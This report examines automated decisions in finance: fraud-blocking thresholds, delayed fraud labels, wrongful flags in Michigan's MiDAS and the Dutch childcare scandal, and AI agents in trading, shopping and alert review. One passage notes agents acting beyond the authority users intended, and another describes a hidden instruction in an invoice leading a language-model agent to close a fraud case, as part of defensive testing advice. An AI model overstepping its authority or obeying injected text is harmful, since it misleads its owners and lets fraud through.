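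Breeden described the project's aims but gave no results. To answer the questions that existing simulations leave open, such a project would need to vary the size of the agents' holdings, the timing of their orders and the mix of models, and find out when a manageable fall becomes a crash. It would also need to include conventional trading programs and human investors, either of which might buy or withdraw from the market.

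For now, the Bank's officials don't think agents control much of the financial system. Breeden said in June that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, though she warned that this could change quickly. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports similar findings from a survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, another British regulator. Of the 105 firms that completed the full survey, 80% had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that people made and carried out. The results describe only the firms that took part, and they provide little information about retail customers who connect agents to their own accounts.

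The Financial Policy Committee reached a similar judgement on 19 November 2026. The Bank of England records the committee's view that the use of agents in systemically important functions still appeared limited, but that safeguards needed to keep pace as firms and customers gave agents more authority. The committee also considered how agents might reinforce one another's behaviour, and noted that actions each firm intended could still destabilise the system when combined.

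The committee's concern extends beyond share trading. Even if every agent does what its owner wants, agents that respond in the same way to the same information could move bank deposits and investments faster. Suppose a bank holds £20 billion in deposits and customers let agents manage a tenth of it. If a competitor raises its interest rate and all the agents move the money within an hour to earn their customers a little more interest, the bank loses £2 billion in deposits. If the customers had taken several weeks to notice the better rate, the bank would have had time to raise its own rate or find other funding.

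## When should a fraud system block a payment on its own?

A fraud system should block a payment on its own when the expected harm from letting it through exceeds the expected harm from stopping it, and a less disruptive check wouldn't be enough. That comparison is simple, but it is much harder to find out how often the system is wrong, because a blocked payment leaves little evidence of what would have happened if it had gone through.

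### From data to action

Suppose someone enters a customer's card details at an online shop and orders a $500 phone. The request reaches the bank that issued the card, and the bank's system retrieves the card's recent history. It compares the amount with the customer's usual spending, checks whether the customer has used this shop before, and counts the card's payments in the past hour. A statistical model combines these measurements into a fraud probability, in this case 5%.

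Using a fixed rule based on that probability, the system can approve the payment, request more proof (such as a one-time passcode sent to the customer's phone), hold the payment while an analyst investigates, or block it. In *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, Deng (2026) describes a version with two thresholds. The system approves payments below the lower one and blocks those above the upper one, and analysts review the rest.

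### Why most flagged payments are legitimate

Fraud is so rare that even a good model flags more honest customers than criminals. If 0.1% of one million payments are fraudulent, a system that catches 90% of the fraud but wrongly flags 1% of the legitimate payments will flag 900 fraudulent payments and 9,990 legitimate ones.

| | Fraudulent | Legitimate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 9,990 | 10,890 |
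| Not flagged | 100 | 989,010 | 989,110 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

The system's precision, the share of flagged payments that are fraudulent, is 900 / 10,890, or about 8%. For every fraudulent payment it catches, it flags about 11 legitimate ones. Catching all 1,000 fraudulent payments would raise precision only to 9%, while cutting the share of legitimate payments it flags from 1% to 0.1% would raise it to 47%.

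The assumed fraud rate is plausible for cards. Criminals took about 5.7p of every £100 spent on UK cards in 2025, according to the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* from UK Finance, the British banks' trade body. Adding the fraud that banks prevented brings the attempted total to about 18p, or 0.18%.

The fraud rate is far lower across all kinds of payment, including large bank transfers. The European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank put it at about 0.002% of the value of payments in 2024 (EBA, 2025). If fraud were also 0.002% of the number of payments, the same system would have a precision of only about 0.2%.

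### The cost of each mistake

Low precision doesn't necessarily make blocking a bad idea, because a missed fraud may cost much more than a wrong block. Let *p* be the probability that a payment is fraudulent, *C* the cost of blocking a legitimate payment, and *F* the loss from approving a fraudulent one. Approving the payment costs *pF* on average, and blocking it costs (1 − *p*)*C*. Blocking is cheaper when

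*pF* > (1 − *p*)*C*, or *p* > *C* / (*C* + *F*).

If *C* is $20 and *F* is $500, the threshold is 20/520, or about 3.8%. The phone order has a 5% chance of being fraudulent, so the bank should block it, even though it is probably genuine. Blocking all 10,890 flagged payments in the table would cost $199,800 in wrong blocks and prevent $450,000 of fraud.

The answer depends heavily on whose costs the bank counts. Twenty dollars might cover the bank's lost fee and a phone call, but not the shop's lost sale or the trouble for a customer stranded abroad. If the full cost of a wrong block were $100, the threshold for blocking would rise to 16.7%. Blocking every flagged payment would then cause $999,000 of harm to prevent the same $450,000 of fraud.

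The possible loss varies too. UK Finance reports an average loss of £158 per case of card fraud in 2025. If a wrong block costs £20, the threshold is about 11%. A bank that uses one threshold for every payment may therefore block too many small payments and too few large ones. In a set of European card payments that Deng tested, fraud's share of the money approved automatically was about three times its share of the number of payments approved automatically.

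### How a hold changes the choice

The bank may do better to hold a payment for an analyst to review than to approve or block it automatically. Suppose a hold costs $4 in staff time and inconvenience, and the analyst catches 80% of the fraud and releases every legitimate payment. If a missed fraud costs $500 and *p* is the probability that the payment is fraudulent, the average cost of a hold is 4 + 0.2 × 500*p*, or 4 + 100*p* dollars.

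| Fraud probability | Approve | Hold | Block | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $2.50 | $4.50 | $19.90 | Approve |
| 5% | $25.00 | $9.00 | $19.00 | Hold |
| 20% | $100.00 | $24.00 | $16.00 | Block |

Under these assumptions, the bank should approve payments below 1%, hold those between 1% and 13.3%, and block the rest. Having the option to hold raises the threshold for blocking from 3.8% to 13.3%, so the bank would no longer block the phone order outright. If each hold cost $15 instead, perhaps because analysts had a long queue, holding would be cheapest only between about 3.8% and 4.2%.

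A shopper at a checkout can't wait for an analyst, so the practical middle option for card payments is to ask for more proof. The EBA and the European Central Bank found that strong customer authentication, which requires at least two kinds of proof, remains effective against the types of fraud it was designed to stop. Criminals have responded by tricking customers into revealing their passcodes. UK Finance still credits these checks with reducing the average loss per case, which fell from £300 in 2016 to £132 in 2025 for purchases made remotely with stolen card details.

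Extra proof of identity is much less useful when a criminal has persuaded the real customer to make the payment, because the customer has the right phone and passcode and wants the payment to go through.

### Why mistakes stay hidden

To set these thresholds well, a bank needs to know how often payments with a given score turn out to be fraudulent. It gets this information late, and only for some payments.

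*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) puts the usual delay after a decision at 30 to 180 days. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) reports that payment companies commonly wait 120 days or more before judging a fraud model. UK Finance notes that victims of investment and romance scams may take years to realise they were scammed.

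The delay can be expensive. If the bank in the example handles a million payments a day and its detection rate falls from 90% to 80%, it misses another 100 frauds a day. At $500 each, the extra losses reach $3 million in 60 days.

Customers often don't report it when the bank blocks a legitimate payment. The bank will eventually hear about most of the 100 frauds it missed, but perhaps only a few of the 9,990 payments it wrongly flagged.

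*A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) separates these two problems. Late reports leave the bank's estimate of the model's accuracy out of date until they arrive, but waiting won't correct the bias that arises when the model's own decisions determine which outcomes the bank sees. The paper also cites a 2026 study in which Parreira and Prati tested eleven datasets with seven lengths of delay and found that measured performance fell as the delay grew.

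A bank can recover some of the missing evidence by checking flagged payments at random. If it contacted the customers behind 5% of the 10,890 flagged payments, it would check about 545 and expect to find 45 frauds. Allowing for sampling error, the estimated precision would be between 6% and 11%, which is accurate enough to show that most of the flagged payments were legitimate.

Criminals also change their behaviour in response to the model. This is one cause of drift, a change in the data or in people's behaviour that makes a trained model less accurate. For example, criminals might notice that the bank nearly always approves $40 grocery orders and start placing them with stolen cards. These orders would look like those the model had learned to approve, but a larger share of such orders would be fraudulent.

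*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* cites evidence that software can detect this kind of drift only if it has confirmed outcomes or the payments themselves also start to look different. In *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels*, Tan, Shih and colleagues (2025) present a method developed at American Express that works before the outcomes arrive. They report that it detects drift better than earlier methods when computing power is limited. It could give early warning of an unusual wave of payments, but it would probably miss the grocery orders.

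Using the model's confidence scores doesn't solve the problem either. According to *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, estimates based on a model's own confidence typically overstate its performance under drift.

### How much automation does the evidence support?

Deng developed a test for whether a bank has enough evidence to let its system act alone. The bank randomly selects payments for analysts to audit and waits for the true outcomes. It then calculates an upper estimate of the system's error rate and adds an allowance for how much the rate may have changed since the audits. The bank can automate an action only if the total is below a limit set in advance.

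Even an audit record with no errors must be long enough to show that the true error rate is low. If that rate is *α*, the chance of *n* audits in a row without an error is (1 − *α*)ⁿ. A bank therefore needs 149 clean audits in a row to rule out an error rate of 2% or more with 95% confidence, and 2,995 to rule out a rate of 0.1% or more.

Audits count for less as they age because the error rate may have changed since. Suppose the limit is 2%, the audits are 30 days old, and the error rate could have risen by 0.05 percentage points a day. The total rise could be 1.5 points, so the bank has to show that the rate was below 0.5% at the time of the audits, which takes 598 clean audits. If the audits are 40 days old, the possible rise is the full 2 points, and no number of audits is enough. Deng also proves that past evidence can't guarantee today's error rate without some assumption about how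 quickly the rate can change.

Deng tested the method on three public datasets, using a statistical model and simulated audits. With no allowance for change, the evidence supported automating 84% of online payments in one dataset, 67% of card payments in another and 81% of bitcoin transactions in the third. Staff still had to review 24%, 46% and 43% of transactions, respectively, because they also audited some that the system had already handled.

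In both payment datasets, every automated decision was an approval. The evidence never supported automatic blocking under Deng's requirement that no more than 5% of blocked payments be legitimate. That requirement is far stricter than the cost rule. Requiring a 95% fraud probability for each block makes sense only if a wrong block costs 19 times as much as a missed fraud, whereas in the phone example a missed fraud costs 25 times as much as a wrong block. Deng's limits were illustrative, but the result suggests that a bank using models like these must accept many wrong blocks if it wants to block automatically.

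The findings were also very sensitive to drift. When Deng allowed for the risk of a wrong approval rising each day by 2.5% of its limit, the share of online payments that the system could handle alone fell from 84% to 5%. In a separate simulation where the risk had risen above the limit, a bank that ignored drift authorised unsafe automation in up to 99.96% of cases, compared with about 4% when it made the correct allowance.

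For online payments, staff had the least work when they audited 10% of payments. They then reviewed 23% of all payments, compared with 27% at a 5% audit rate and 38% at a 30% rate. Too many audits took up the staff's time, but the bank couldn't justify automation if they did too few.

A real bank might get quite different percentages. About 3.7% of the online payments in Deng's test period were fraudulent, far more than a bank would normally see. The simulated outcomes for that dataset also arrived after three days, while real fraud reports can take months, which would make automation harder to justify.

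### The case for automatic blocking

A card check takes a fraction of a second, so a bank that won't block payments automatically must either approve suspicious ones or rely on customers to prove who they are. A criminal with both the card details and a stolen passcode could then spend freely.

UK Finance reports that banks prevented £1.33 billion of card fraud in 2025, more than twice the £595 million that criminals obtained. Across all unauthorised fraud, meaning payments made without the account holder's permission, banks stopped 70p of every £1 attempted. The number of card fraud cases rose by 11% that year, but total losses hardly changed.

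Fraud controls in Europe also seem to have roughly kept pace. The EBA and the European Central Bank report that the value of fraud rose from €3.5 billion in 2023 to €4.2 billion in 2024 but remained about the same share of all payments.

These figures are good evidence that fraud controls as a whole prevent large losses, but they don't show how much automatic blocking contributes. The UK Finance total covers every kind of prevention, and UK Finance's members have an interest in showing that their controls work. The total also measures only the benefit. A bank could raise its prevention figure by blocking more payments, including legitimate ones.

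Accuracy tests by companies that build fraud models call for similar caution. The Ant International trial described earlier supports treating the riskiest payments differently, but many of those payments may still have been legitimate.

### Card payments and instant transfers

Banks can usually refund a card payment they wrongly approved. UK Finance found that customers receive a full refund in more than 98% of unauthorised fraud cases, FF News reports. Customers tricked into sending a bank transfer are less likely to recover their money. Verafin's *Fraud remains a national security threat* cites UK Finance data showing that banks repaid 61% of the money lost in these authorised scams in 2025. In the European Economic Area, customers bore about 85% of fraud losses on bank transfers in 2024, according to FStech's *Payment fraud rate in EEA remained stable in 2024*.

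Transfer scams are also larger. UK Finance's totals imply an average loss of about £2,300 per authorised scam, almost 15 times the average for card fraud. If a wrong block costs £20, the blocking threshold is 11% for the average card fraud and 0.9% for the average scam. But stopping a legitimate transfer may delay wages or a house purchase. If this raises the cost of a wrong block to £200, the threshold for the average scam rises to about 8%.

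If the customer bears the whole loss from a fraud, *F* is close to zero for the bank, and the bank has little financial reason to stop the payment. Since October 2024, British rules have required banks to reimburse most victims of authorised scams on domestic transfers, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving banks split the cost equally.

In Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), commissioned by the British payments regulator, banks and other payment firms describe adding warnings, questions, delays and account freezes. The evaluation estimates that losses from the scams covered by the rules fell by £73 million a year and that there were about 34,800 fewer scams.

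UK Finance, by contrast, reports that losses from authorised scams rose by 19% in 2025, to £576 million. Both findings can be right because they cover different periods and payments. Frontier Economics compared part of 2023 with the first half of 2025, and left out international transfers and scams that victims took more than six months to report. UK Finance covers a wider range of payments and counts a scam when a bank confirms it, even if it began years earlier.

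The evaluation has a serious gap because Frontier Economics could estimate the fraud avoided but not the disruption to honest customers. The payment firms did not provide comparable data on how many payments they held, how many of their alerts were false positives, or how many legitimate payments they delayed. One firm said it held more payments after the rules took effect but later stopped fewer genuine ones, which is encouraging but hard to generalise from.

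Criminals may also have moved to international scams, which the rules don't cover. Losses from these scams rose by £39 million a year between 2023 and 2025. If the rules caused all of that increase, and unreported scams fell as much as reported ones, Frontier Economics estimates a net result between a cost of £4 million and a benefit of £8 million a year. It still considers a benefit more likely, because scams would probably have increased without the rules.

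### The British power to delay a payment

Since 30 October 2024, British law has let a bank delay a suspicious transfer for up to four business days. The FCA's *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024) explains the conditions. The bank must have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer, and must establish them by the end of the next business day. The power covers payments in sterling within the United Kingdom, but not card payments that the shop initiates.

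Suppose a customer orders a £5,000 transfer on a Monday morning, in a week without public holidays, and the system flags it. The bank has until the end of Tuesday to establish its grounds for suspicion and tell the customer about the delay and the reasons for it. It then has until the end of Friday to contact the customer, the police or the receiving bank. If it learns on Wednesday that the payment is genuine, it must send the money without waiting for Friday.

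The bank must also cover any interest or charges that the delay causes, such as a late-payment fee on a credit card bill. It doesn't have to compensate the customer for wider losses, such as a missed investment, so the customer still bears some of the harm from a wrong hold.

The legal test may rule out a delay that the cost rule supports. For a £5,000 transfer, a cheap hold could be worthwhile at a fraud probability well below 1%. But the FCA requires an objective factual basis for suspicion and warns that an unusual payment isn't necessarily suspicious. A low score may justify a closer look, but probably not a delay of several days without further evidence. The law therefore gives honest customers some protection that a calculation of average costs would not.

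Delaying the payment helps against this kind of scam because the victim may need time to recognise the deception. If the bank refuses the payment instead, a victim who trusts the criminal may send the money through another bank. The FCA's guidance allows the bank to try to dissuade the customer from doing so. Instant euro transfers have a ten-second limit, which gives a bank time to reject a payment but not to talk to the customer.

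The case for automation is strongest when the system only delays a transfer briefly while a person checks whether the suspicion is justified. A mistaken delay is easier to reverse than a completed transfer or a final refusal. The FCA expects banks to record why they delayed each payment, for how long, and whether they eventually sent it. Comparable records from every bank would supply much of the evidence that Frontier Economics could not obtain.

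### When the customer is a shopping agent

AI agents that shop for their owners may make fraud models less accurate. FICO, which sells fraud-detection software, argues in *How Fraud Defences Must Evolve to Protect Agentic Commerce* that existing models are designed for human buyers. Some systems, for example, measure how a person types or handles a phone, but an agent that connects directly to a shop's software produces no such data. Many purchases within seconds used to be a strong sign of fraud, but an authorised agent might make them legitimately.

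The argument is plausible, but FICO gives no test results and is promoting its own product as a remedy. A useful test would have people and their agents make the same purchases, then compare how often a fraud system flagged each group. It would also include purchases that criminals made through agents with stolen cards.

A bank that tracks only its system's overall precision could easily miss the problem. Suppose agents make 20,000 of the million payments in the earlier example, all of them legitimate, and the system wrongly flags 10% of these instead of 1%. Its overall precision would fall only from 8.3% to 7.1%.

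Exempting agents from the usual checks would be risky, because criminals could then pretend to be agents. A separate virtual card for the agent, like the one Robinhood offers, is a better starting point. The bank can then tell which payments the owner has delegated, compare them with the agent's previous purchases, and enforce a spending limit even when it can't predict the agent's behaviour.

Agents also make it harder to tell fraud from a mistake. Ruppert warns that an agent may act beyond the authority its user intended to give it, and the Bank of England reports that recent incidents have shown how hard this kind of behaviour is to control. If an agent told to buy one pair of shoes buys three, the user may dispute the payment even though no criminal was involved. If the bank records the dispute as fraud and trains its model on it, the model may start flagging ordinary agent purchases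 as suspicious. The bank would need a separate category for purchases that an authorised agent got wrong.

FICO also points out that one agent may pass a task to another, which may pass it to a third. The bank might then see a valid card and a normal amount but have no record of what the owner asked for. The bank can't tell from a fraud score whether the owner authorised the purchase. It would need a record of the owner's instruction and of each agent that acted on it.

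### When an agent investigates the alert

Banks can use language-model agents too. An analyst investigating an alert may have to search several systems for the customer's payment history, devices and earlier cases. In Retail Banker International, Pedro Barata of Feedzai, another fraud-software company, argues that agents should gather and summarise this information while people make the final decision. He claims this can shorten investigations and help reduce false positives, but he gives no measurements.

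Ruppert says brokers are beginning to explore agents that monitor alerts for money laundering and market manipulation, with varying levels of human oversight. He warns that agents may lack specialist knowledge and that their reasoning may be hard to trace. A poor summary from an agent can mislead an analyst, but the analyst can still check the original records. If the agent closes the alert itself, probably nobody will look at the case again unless a victim complains.

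Whether an agent should close alerts depends on how much fraud it dismisses. If the bank holds all 10,890 flagged payments from the earlier example, an agent that correctly closes 95% of the legitimate cases and wrongly closes 5% of the fraudulent ones would clear about 9,535 alerts. At $4 per review, this would save about $38,000, but it would also release 45 fraudulent payments. Analysts who catch 80% of fraud would have stopped 36 of these, so the extra loss would be $18,000. This is less than the savings, so the agent would be worth using.

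If the agent wrongly closed 15% of the fraud cases instead, the extra loss would be $54,000, more than the saving. The break-even point is about 11%. Even at 15%, only about 1.4% of the closed alerts would be fraudulent, so a manager who read 50 of them would have a roughly even chance of finding no mistakes.

A better test would mix confirmed fraud cases in with the agent's normal work. With 200 of these cases, a 5% error rate would produce about 10 wrong closures and a 15% rate about 30, a difference that is easy to see. Old cases don't represent new kinds of fraud, so the bank would also need to keep sending analysts a random sample of closed alerts as criminals changed their methods.

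The test should include attempts to mislead the agent. A criminal may be able to write the payment reference, the invoice or the explanation that the agent reads. A conventional scoring model may not use that text, but a convincing story or an instruction hidden in an invoice could lead a language model to close the case. Until an agent has passed this test, a bank could let it gather evidence and recommend closing an alert, but require an analyst to approve the release of any held payment.

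## What happens to people wrongly flagged as fraudsters?

A person wrongly flagged as a fraudster may lose a few minutes at a till or several years to a legal dispute, depending on what the bank or agency does with the flag.

| | Declined purchase | Frozen account | Formal accusation |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long it lasts | Minutes, if the customer can pay another way | Days to months | Months to years |
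| What it costs | A lost sale, some embarrassment | Wages out of reach, missed rent, late fees | Repayments, penalties, seized income, a record of fraud |
| How the person corrects it | Confirms the payment or uses another card | Sends documents and waits for the bank | Appeals before a deadline, and may have to go to court |

The same suspicion can justify one of these actions and not another. Under the cost rule in the previous section, a bank could reasonably decline a $500 order with a 5% chance of fraud because a wrong decline cost only $20. If a wrong accusation cost the accused person $25,000 and a missed fraud cost $5,000, an accusation would be worthwhile only if the probability of fraud exceeded 25,000 / 30,000, or about 83%.

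### Frozen and closed accounts

Published figures cover account closures and complaints, but not how many closures were mistakes. O'Donnell (2026) reports in *Debanking skyrockets to record high as nearly 500,000 accounts shut down* that British banks closed 453,230 accounts in 2025, compared with 408,000 in the 2023–24 tax year. The banks gave financial crime as the reason most often. UK Finance replied that banks close accounts only after extensive review.

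Few of these customers reach the ombudsman, who settles disputes between customers and financial firms. Today in the Markets' *'Debanking' complaints to UK financial ombudsman surge* reports almost 3,900 complaints about account closures in the year to April 2024, about one for every 100 accounts closed. The ombudsman sided with the customer in 36% of its rulings. That percentage can't be applied to all closures, because people with strong cases may be more likely to complain, while others with equally strong cases may give up. The figures also don't distinguish closures that began with an automated flag from other closures.

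The Channel Islands' ombudsman opened 405 formal cases in 2025, and about 14% of cases involved frozen or closed accounts, according to Guernsey Press' *Banking disputes dominate ombudsman's workload* (2026). The ombudsman criticised some banks for leaving customers uncertain, even when those customers had done nothing wrong.

A complaint can take a long time to resolve. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025/26* (2026) shows that the British ombudsman resolved 77% of its cases within six months, excluding disputes about car-finance commission. The figure covers all other kinds of financial complaint, but someone who can't access their wages needs an answer much sooner.

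New British rules require a bank to give 90 days' notice before it closes a payment account, with reasons specific enough for the customer to understand, if the contract was made since 28 April 2026 (Regulation Tomorrow, *The Payment Services and Payment Accounts (Contract Termination) (Amendment) Regulations 2025*, 2025). But O'Donnell notes that banks are exempt where they need to comply with financial-crime rules, so a customer wrongly suspected of fraud may get neither the notice nor the reasons. The rules also cover closures, not freezes, which can do much of the same harm on the day they start.

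### How MiDAS accused people of fraud

On 1 October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency switched on MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System. It followed fixed rules and had no statistical fraud model or language-model agent. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020) describes how it worked. Reducing human discretion was part of the purpose, since one contractor had recommended automation to change a culture in which, it said, "staff is reluctant to render a determination of fraud" because the penalties seemed too harsh.

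MiDAS compared the benefits a person had claimed with the wages employers reported every quarter. If an employer gave only a total, the system divided it equally among the 13 weeks. If a woman earned $1,300 a week for five weeks, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other eight, her employer would report $6,500. MiDAS would record $500 for every week, so she would appear to have worked throughout her eight weeks of unemployment.

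The system then sent a questionnaire asking whether the person had intentionally given false information and why they believed they were entitled to benefits. People who had chosen paperless contact got an email telling them to check their online account, with no mention of fraud. MiDAS reviewed claims going back as far as six years, so by then many recipients had stopped claiming and had little reason to log in.

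People on paperless contact had 10 days to respond and the others had 14. Anyone who missed the deadline was judged guilty of intentional fraud by default. The decision tree also classified people as having committed fraud if they ticked "I needed the money" or said that someone else had filed the claim, even if they had also denied giving false information on purpose. Michigan law defines fraud as an intentional misrepresentation, but MiDAS had no way to assess intent.

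Claimants had to repay the money plus a penalty of twice the overpayment if it was below $500 and four times the overpayment otherwise, with interest of 1% a month. One claimant received a demand for $7,095 in benefits and a $28,380 penalty. If nobody appealed within 30 days, MiDAS automatically issued a demand for payment. The agency could then take the person's tax refunds and part of their wages.

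The number of findings that had no human review is disputed. Bridge Michigan (2024) reports that the state later acknowledged failing to have a person double-check the computer's conclusions. In the federal case, however, the claimants dropped their argument that staff were hardly ever involved and argued instead that the checks were cursory. The agency estimated that only 14.8% of the findings might have been fully automatic, while its later review classed 64% of the unappealed cases as resolved by computer. The figures may differ because of whether a clerk who recorded a missing reply counted as a reviewer. Staff who made the final decision used the same decision trees, so a staff member's name on the file did not prove that anyone had considered whether the claimant meant to deceive.

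### What the 93% measures

The agency stopped the automatic findings in August 2015 and then began to review old cases. By late 2016 it had overturned 93% of the first 22,427, according to FOX 17's *State overturns thousands of unemployment fraud cases, repays millions* (2016). Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017) gives the exact number overturned as 20,965.

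*Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017) reports that, in the full review, the state reversed 85% of 40,195 findings resolved by computer, a lower rate than in the first 22,427 cases. If the 40,195 include those cases, the state reversed about 74% of the rest. It also reversed 44% of another 22,589 findings that the computer had started and then referred to an investigator.

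The gap between 85% and 44% suggests that investigators prevented some wrong findings, but the computer may have referred a different kind of case to them, which could also explain the gap. Even with human involvement, the findings were unreliable.

The agency also says that in most of the reversed cases, people had been overpaid but had not intended to commit fraud. According to the court, the reviewers overturned every finding that rested only on an unanswered questionnaire. The 93% therefore measures how often the evidence failed to support an accusation of fraud, not how often MiDAS was wrong about an overpayment. That is still a very serious failure, because the accusation could multiply the debt by five.

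MiDAS might have been defensible as a tool for finding possible overpayments. A letter asking someone to explain a difference in the wage records does little harm if the records are wrong. The serious harm came from using the same rules to determine what the person had intended, set the penalty and start collecting it.

People flagged by Michigan's system could appeal throughout, but few did. About 7% of cases, 4,955 in all, went through appeals. The later review reversed roughly 44,000 findings that nobody had appealed. Even if every appeal had succeeded, appeals would have corrected only about a tenth of the findings eventually overturned.

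### Nine years to a settlement

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency told Grant Bauserman in December 2014 that he owed $19,910, according to the Michigan Supreme Court's opinion in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022). He appealed on time through the agency's website, and the agency forwarded his protest for a hearing, but the hearings office sent it back. The agency took his tax refund in June 2015, before the matter was resolved. In September, it concluded that he had been eligible for the benefits and had hidden nothing, and it later returned the money.

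By then, Bauserman had sued. The state argued that people in his position couldn't claim damages for a breach of their constitutional rights. In July 2022, the Michigan Supreme Court ruled 4–3 that they could if they proved their allegations. Three months later, the state agreed to pay $20 million, and a judge gave final approval on 29 January 2024, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). WXYZ's *3,000+ Michiganders will finally be reimbursed after wrongfully accused of unemployment fraud* reports that more than 3,000 people shared the settlement. That is an average of less than $6,700 each before legal fees. The agency had separately promised more than $20.8 million in refunds in 2017.

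The federal lawsuit was less successful. In 2020, the district court saw strong evidence that MiDAS's built-in procedures failed basic standards of fairness, but it refused to let the claimants sue as a group because their experiences differed too much. Some had never received a notice, while others had probably ignored one. Someone had checked one claimant's online account 22 times between the questionnaire and the fraud finding.

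An appeals court then ruled in favour of two agency supervisors in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc.* (published by FindLaw). It emphasised that the four remaining claimants had received notices and could have appealed months or years before they lost any money. The judges found that no earlier case had clearly established that the notices were unlawful, but did not decide whether they were fair. The ruling is a reasonable objection to the claim that nobody had a chance to respond, but it doesn't show that the fraud findings were accurate.

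### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, thousands of families suffered badly even though officials reviewed cases. From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a statistical model to score applications for childcare benefit and sent the riskiest to its staff. The Dutch Data Protection Authority concluded in 2020 that the model was discriminatory because it had used whether an applicant was a Dutch citizen as a risk indicator. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the staff had no information about why the model had given an application a high score.

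The model influenced who was checked, but not how much they owed. The tax authority read the law as all-or-nothing, so a parent who received €10,000 and couldn't prove they had paid the last few hundred euros of childcare costs might have to repay the full €10,000. The country's highest administrative court accepted this reading until October 2019.

Officials made matters worse through decisions that did not depend on a model. They stopped payments to whole groups of parents because they suspected the childcare agency those parents used, and refused normal repayment plans to people they labelled as deliberate or grossly negligent offenders. *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), a parliamentary inquiry report published in December 2020, blamed ministers, officials, parliament and the courts. The government resigned the following month.

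Removing the Dutch model would have ended one source of discrimination, but parents whom officials selected in other ways would have faced the same debts. In Michigan, the software itself made a finding of fraud when someone didn't reply. Human reviewers could have helped there if they had been free to consider intent. Dutch reviewers would also have needed a law, or an interpretation of the law, that allowed smaller repayments.

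### What benefit cases can teach banks

Both systems handled benefit claims and neither had to act within seconds, so the scandals are weak evidence about whether a bank should let software decline a card payment. MiDAS examined claims that were sometimes years old, so waiting a week for human review would have done the state very little harm. Public agencies can also take tax refunds and wages in ways that a bank usually can't.

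The cases are better evidence about the effects of removing meaningful review before a serious consequence. Freezing an account is more serious than declining a transaction but less serious than imposing a penalty. Software may need to freeze an account immediately, because a thief could empty it in seconds. Once the money is safe, that urgency no longer justifies continuing the freeze for a second week without a person examining the case.

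### What makes a later correction real

An appeal is a form of override that the affected person has to start, so it can work only if that person knows about the decision. Michigan kept sending letters to addresses even after earlier ones had come back undelivered. One claimant gave the agency her new address at a homeless shelter, but it never resent the questionnaire. An institution can pause collection when a letter is returned.

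The notice also has to give a reason the person can answer. MiDAS's second notice stated that the claimant's actions indicated an intention to mislead, but did not explain how. A usable notice to the woman in the earlier example would state that her employer had reported $6,500 for the quarter, that MiDAS had divided this equally among the weeks, and that payslips showing which weeks she worked would settle the question.

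Someone with the original evidence and the power to reach a different result must then read the flagged person's answer. A call-centre employee who can see a freeze but can't lift it only passes on messages, as does an investigator who must follow the decision tree that produced the accusation. Even a reviewer with that power may not use it well.

Institutions should face deadlines as well as the people they accuse. Michigan gave people 10 or 14 days to reply, then took almost ten months to clear Bauserman. A better default would end a freeze after a set time unless a named employee confirms it, and suspend collection during an appeal. Michigan adopted the suspension of collection (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases*, 2017). Automatic release would occasionally let a criminal withdraw the money,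 so a bank would need enough staff to review the serious cases before the freeze expires.

Finally, the institution has to restore the person to the position they were in before the flag. If a bank freezes $2,000 for a month and the customer pays $150 in late fees as a result, releasing the $2,000 leaves the customer $150 short. The bank should also remove the fraud label from its records and from any database it shares with other banks. Otherwise another system may flag the same person again.

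### When the bank can't explain

Banks object that explanations help criminals, which is sometimes true. If a bank reveals that it blocks a fourth payment to a new recipient within an hour, a thief will stop at three. But an honest customer rarely needs to know the threshold. The bank can usually just identify the payment and ask for an invoice, which a thief may struggle to produce. Michigan had even less reason for secrecy, because the facts it left out were the claimant's own wages.

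Under Britain's anti-money-laundering law, bank staff can commit an offence by telling a customer about a report of suspected money laundering if doing so is likely to prejudice an investigation. Under the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, a bank that asks for consent to a suspicious transaction may have to wait seven working days for an answer, and another 31 days if the authorities refuse. A court can extend the wait by up to 186 days. An innocent customer could therefore spend months without access to the money or a full explanation.

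When the customer can't see the accusation, someone else has to test it for them. The bank could ask a senior employee who did not make the original decision to review the evidence at fixed intervals, and let an ombudsman or court see the file in confidence. Where the law permits, it could also release enough money for food and rent. These measures are weaker than a proper chance to reply, because the customer may be the only person who knows that a suspicious deposit came from the sale of a car. A bank should therefore explain a fraud flag to the customer unless the law forbids it or the explanation would expose a detection method.

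## Should AI agents repair live computer systems without approval?

An AI agent can reasonably restart a stuck program without approval, but it should need approval to delete data or change network settings. Speed matters more here than in the benefit cases, because a website that is down loses customers until someone repairs it. But a wrong repair can turn a small fault into a long outage, and in tests agents still often choose the wrong repair.

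### From alert to repair

Suppose that at 2 a.m. an online shop releases a new version of its checkout program that has the wrong address for the payment service, so customers can no longer pay. A person or an agent has to notice the problem, find its cause, choose a fix and check whether it worked.

Detection is easy in this example because the share of failed payments jumps from 0.5% to 40%, which triggers an alert under a fixed rule. Detection is harder when several faults overlap. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) ran agents on three simulated online services with many faults at once. Depending on the service, between 39% and 76% of alerts could have come from more than one active fault.

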